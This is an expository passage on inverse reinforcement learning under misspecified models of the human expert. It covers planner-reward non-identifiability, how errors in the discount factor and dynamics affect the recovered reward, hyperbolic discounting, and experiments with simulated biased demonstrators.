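An expert who has not noticed that a button is worn out violates the observer's behavioural model, but the observer still recovers a reward. The same is true if the expert is a cat that walks over the two buttons and presses "move" 60 per cent of the time in A and 30 per cent of the time in B. An observer who assumes that the cat is soft-optimal with α = 1 can explain its behaviour by using the logarithms of the four action probabilities as rewards: −0.51 for moving in A, −0.92 for staying in A, −0.36 for staying in B and −1.20 for moving in B.

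The same works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that such probabilities are always the softmax of some Q-function, and that every Q-function corresponds to some reward. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the expert was maximising the reward. The observer can detect the mistake only by making a further assumption, such as that the reward depends only on the state. The cat would then have to press the button for B equally often in both states, but it presses it 60 per cent of the time in A and 70 per cent in B.

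### Planners and rewards

An observer who doesn't want to assume a behavioural model has to infer it together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour cannot determine both. They call the rule that turns a person's reward into a policy a planner, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same one. Each pair in the table produces an expert who moves in A and stays in B:

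| Planner | Reward | What an assistant that maximises this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 1 for arriving in B | Goes to B and stays there |
| Minimises the return | −1 for arriving in B | Goes to A and stays there |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the expert's own actions, 0 for others | Presses the same buttons as the expert |
| Moves in A and stays in B, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |

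The planner in the last row ignores the reward, so it would fit with any other reward too. Watching the expert in more environments, which removed much of the ambiguity in the previous section, doesn't help here because a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R behave identically in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and co-authors to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

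Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Running a planner on its reward gives the policy, so the program for any pair that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But adding a few lines to that shortest program is enough to output either of the last two pairs in the table. Those two pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations, although neither gives useful information about what the person wants.

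The true pair of planner and reward is probably more complex. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so choosing a particular pair adds information that isn't in the behaviour. These reasons don't prove the claim, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture.

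The problem with the minimiser does not depend on this conjecture. Turning a pair into its negative takes two minus signs, so the two pairs have almost the same complexity. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so even a few bits can matter. But which pair has the shorter program depends on the programming language, not on the person.

Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time does not help either, because the planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Some have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the last two pairs, but not a pair that combines them by using one in half of the states and the other in the rest.

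*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares the problem with two physical theories that make identical predictions. Data can never change their relative probability, but this is harmless because either theory works for prediction. An assistant that has to choose between R and −R is in a worse position because it needs the reward to decide what to do.

### Assumptions that data cannot supply

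People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them will be enough to infer preferences. Each of the three standard behavioural models is a very strong normative assumption, because it fixes the planner completely.

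The way someone makes a decision is also evidence of what they want. In an example from their paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe his hand is even better because he seems confident. Her call fits both explanations. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is low. This only works if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

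Another approach is to learn the planner from data, as Shah and co-authors did in 2019 using demonstrations from several similar tasks. They concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the learned planner was only slightly better than assuming a Boltzmann-rational expert. Shah and co-authors blamed this on their neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact method.

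Learning the planner is easier if we know the reward in some of the tasks. If we see someone pick up money in a task where we know they want it, we can rule out a planner that minimises reward. To infer what they want in other tasks, we then have to assume that they plan the same way there.

### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

Every behavioural model will be wrong to some degree, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate study an observer who assumes one model while the expert follows another. The observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that produces the expert's policy under the assumed model. The table shows when this reward is guaranteed to agree with the true one in the same environment:

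| Assumed model | Ranks all policies correctly if the expert is | Has the correct optimal policies if the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational, with any β | takes every action sometimes, and the optimal ones most often |
| Soft-optimal | soft-optimal, with any α | meets a condition that has no simple description |
| Optimal | (no guarantee, even if the model is correct) | is exactly as assumed, and takes every optimal action |

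An error in β or α only changes the scale of the reward, so the order of the policies stays the same.

We can also recover the best policy despite some larger errors in the Boltzmann-rational model. Suppose the expert pays more attention in B, and so presses the better button 71 per cent of the time in A and 90 per cent in B. The observer infers a gap in value of 0.89 in A and 2.20 in B, when the true gap is 0.89 in both. Moving in A and staying in B is still the best policy under the recovered reward. But "always stay" is better than "always move" under this reward, although the two are equally good under the true reward.

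The optimality model has no such tolerance, as the earlier example of the driver with two equally fast routes shows.

Confusing the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models can change which policy is best under the inferred reward. Suppose an expert chooses between a room with one button that gives a reward of 1 and a room with ten buttons that give no reward, and the task ends after one press. With α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, a soft-optimal expert enters the room with ten buttons 66 per cent of the time, because it can act more unpredictably there. An observer who assumes this expert is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that the room with no reward is better.

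### Why small errors can have large effects

None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the dynamics. Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a similar ranking of policies, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would.

Potential shaping that is harmless under one discount factor can change the best policy under another, as an earlier section showed for transfer. A mistake by the observer creates the same mismatch. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.51. For every function v of the state, the reward

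log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.51E[v(s')]

fits the expert's policy under the observer's model. If v is 0 in A and 200 in B, the mismatch amounts to a penalty of 2 for each arrival in B, which outweighs the true reward of 1. An agent that optimises this reward with the expert's own discount factor therefore avoids B. If the observer's error were only 0.001, a v(B) of 2,000 would do the same damage.

An error in the assumed dynamics has a similar effect through S'-redistribution. An observer who believes that "move" works 81 per cent of the time, when it works 80 per cent of the time, can make as serious an error as the earlier agent whose button changed by the same amount.

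Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the recovered reward with the STARC distance, which is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for opposite rankings. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, the recovered reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. The only exception is that the discount factor does not matter in environments where actions do not affect the next state. The bound arises because two rewards can produce the same behaviour under one discount factor and still be at distance 1, or nearly 1, under another. The algorithm infers the same reward in both cases, and by the triangle inequality that reward must be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

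They also consider errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable with a finite record of behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 presses the button for B 50.2 per cent of the time if the reward for arriving in B is 0.01, and 49.8 per cent of the time if it is −0.01. The two policies are almost the same, but the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without changing the behaviour.

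This last result matters most for experts who hardly care about the outcome. If the expert's true rate is 71 per cent and the observer records 72, the inferred gap in value rises only from about 0.89 to 0.94. The results about discount factors and dynamics also describe the worst case. To reverse the expert's preference, the observer above had to choose rewards between −82 and 178 that almost cancel. Choosing v = 0 instead gives the reward log π, which doesn't contain the discount factor.

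Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards might remove the harmful cases, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. In the example, an observer who assumes a state-only reward and a discount factor of 0.6 infers that being in B is worth 1.63 more than being in A. The true difference is 2, so the error is modest and the observer ranks the policies correctly.

### Experts who do not discount exponentially

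All of these models assume that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Psychologists have collected much evidence that people instead discount hyperbolically, so that a step of delay matters more in the near future than later on. For example, a reward after t steps might be worth 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value. A person who discounts like this prefers a reward of 15 in six steps to a reward of 10 in five, because 15/7 is more than 10/6. Five steps later, the same person takes the 10 immediately, because the 15 is still one step away and worth only 7.5.

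An exponential discounter would not change their mind in this way. An observer who assumes exponential discounting can still explain both choices by concluding that the person enjoys taking the smaller reward for some other reason, even though the person may regret it.

Potential shaping also stops being harmless. If d(t) is the weight of a reward after t steps, the shaping terms along a trajectory add up to

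−Φ(s₀) + Σ [γd(t) − d(t+1)] Φ(sₜ₊₁)

The sum disappears for every Φ only if d(t+1) is always γ times d(t), which is exponential discounting. With the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the ratio starts at 1/2 and rises towards 1, so no single γ works. Two rewards that are equivalent under exponential discounting can therefore lead a hyperbolic expert to act differently. The theorem about wrong discount factors does not carry over directly, because it assumes a model under which shaping has no effect. Skalse and Abate left open in 2024 whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

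An observer can instead include the bias in the model of the expert. In 2015, Evans and co-authors modeled hyperbolic discounting and other biases this way, and used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's biases and preferences together.

### Experiments with biased experts

These effects are difficult to test on people because a person's true reward is unknown, so Chan and colleagues simulated the experts. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time to produce eight biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, hyperbolic discounting and overconfidence about controlling random events. They used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions, and 64 possible rewards. After up to 30 steps of behaviour, they computed the exact posterior and measured the probability it assigned to the true reward.

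When the observer wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational expert, its inferences could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person on a grid might walk to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The observer would then conclude that the larger reward can't be worth much more. In many cases, the observer did much better if it knew the type of bias, even if it had the strength wrong.

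A biased expert can be more informative than a rational one if the observer has the correct model of the expert. Chan and colleagues found this for seven of the eight biases, including hyperbolic discounting, but they chose the most informative strength for each bias. Their comparison therefore shows that some amount of bias can help, but it doesn't show that people's actual biases do.

They found the same in a driving simulator with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they valued speed enough, and otherwise merged. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four rewards:

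| Planning horizon | Typical posterior probability of the true reward | Similarity of estimated and true reward | Normalised return from optimising the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The percentages are geometric means calculated from the reported log losses. Guessing at random among four rewards would score 25 per cent. The last two columns come from a second method, which estimates a single reward. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights.

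Hong and colleagues prove that the error in the inferred reward need not shrink as the model of the demonstrator improves. When actions are continuous, the demonstrator's policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and still lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. However, their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that if log π(a|s) is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the model.

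In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error behaved as this bound predicts. They used three grids with an unknown reward at the goal, and the game Lunar Lander with an unknown location for the landing pad. Simulated demonstrators misjudged the dynamics, were short-sighted or were still learning the game. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people, then moved the observer's model in small steps from a near-optimal player towards this policy. The estimate of the landing pad's position became more accurate as the model got closer to the policy.

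This is encouraging, but each task has a single unknown number, and Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine it uniquely. The experiments therefore exclude the large errors that potential shaping and S'-redistribution can hide, which make Skalse and Abate's results so negative. The example with a state-only reward, where a wrong discount factor changed 2 to 1.63, is similar. Skalse and Abate also object that the condition on log π is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often it holds. The test with people covers only models between a near-optimal player and the average of 10 players, so it gives little evidence about other kinds of error.

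### Imitation and preferences

A wrong model does much less harm if the purpose is imitation. The observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.51 can use that same factor to train a soft-optimal agent on the recovered reward. The agent will press the better button 71 per cent of the time, exactly like the expert, even if the reward for arriving in B has the wrong sign under the correct factor. The error in inferring the reward from behaviour cancels when the observer uses the same model to derive behaviour from the reward. Similarly, an agent that minimises −R behaves exactly like one that maximises R.

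In the driving results, when drivers planned seven steps ahead, the estimated reward matched the true one poorly, with a similarity of 0.350. Optimising it still gave a normalised return of 0.856, because very different rewards led to similar driving. The estimate could therefore be used to make a car merge safely, but not to learn how much the driver values speed.

The errors in the assumed model and the recovered reward do not cancel when an observer reads the reward as a person's preferences, or gives it to an agent that plans better than the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the product. Another explanation is that the advertisements led people to act against their preferences. Both explanations fit every purchase, and a system that infers the first will keep showing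 the advertisements.

For this second purpose, Skalse and Abate recommend checking recovered rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data. They also point to planning methods that allow for errors in the reward.
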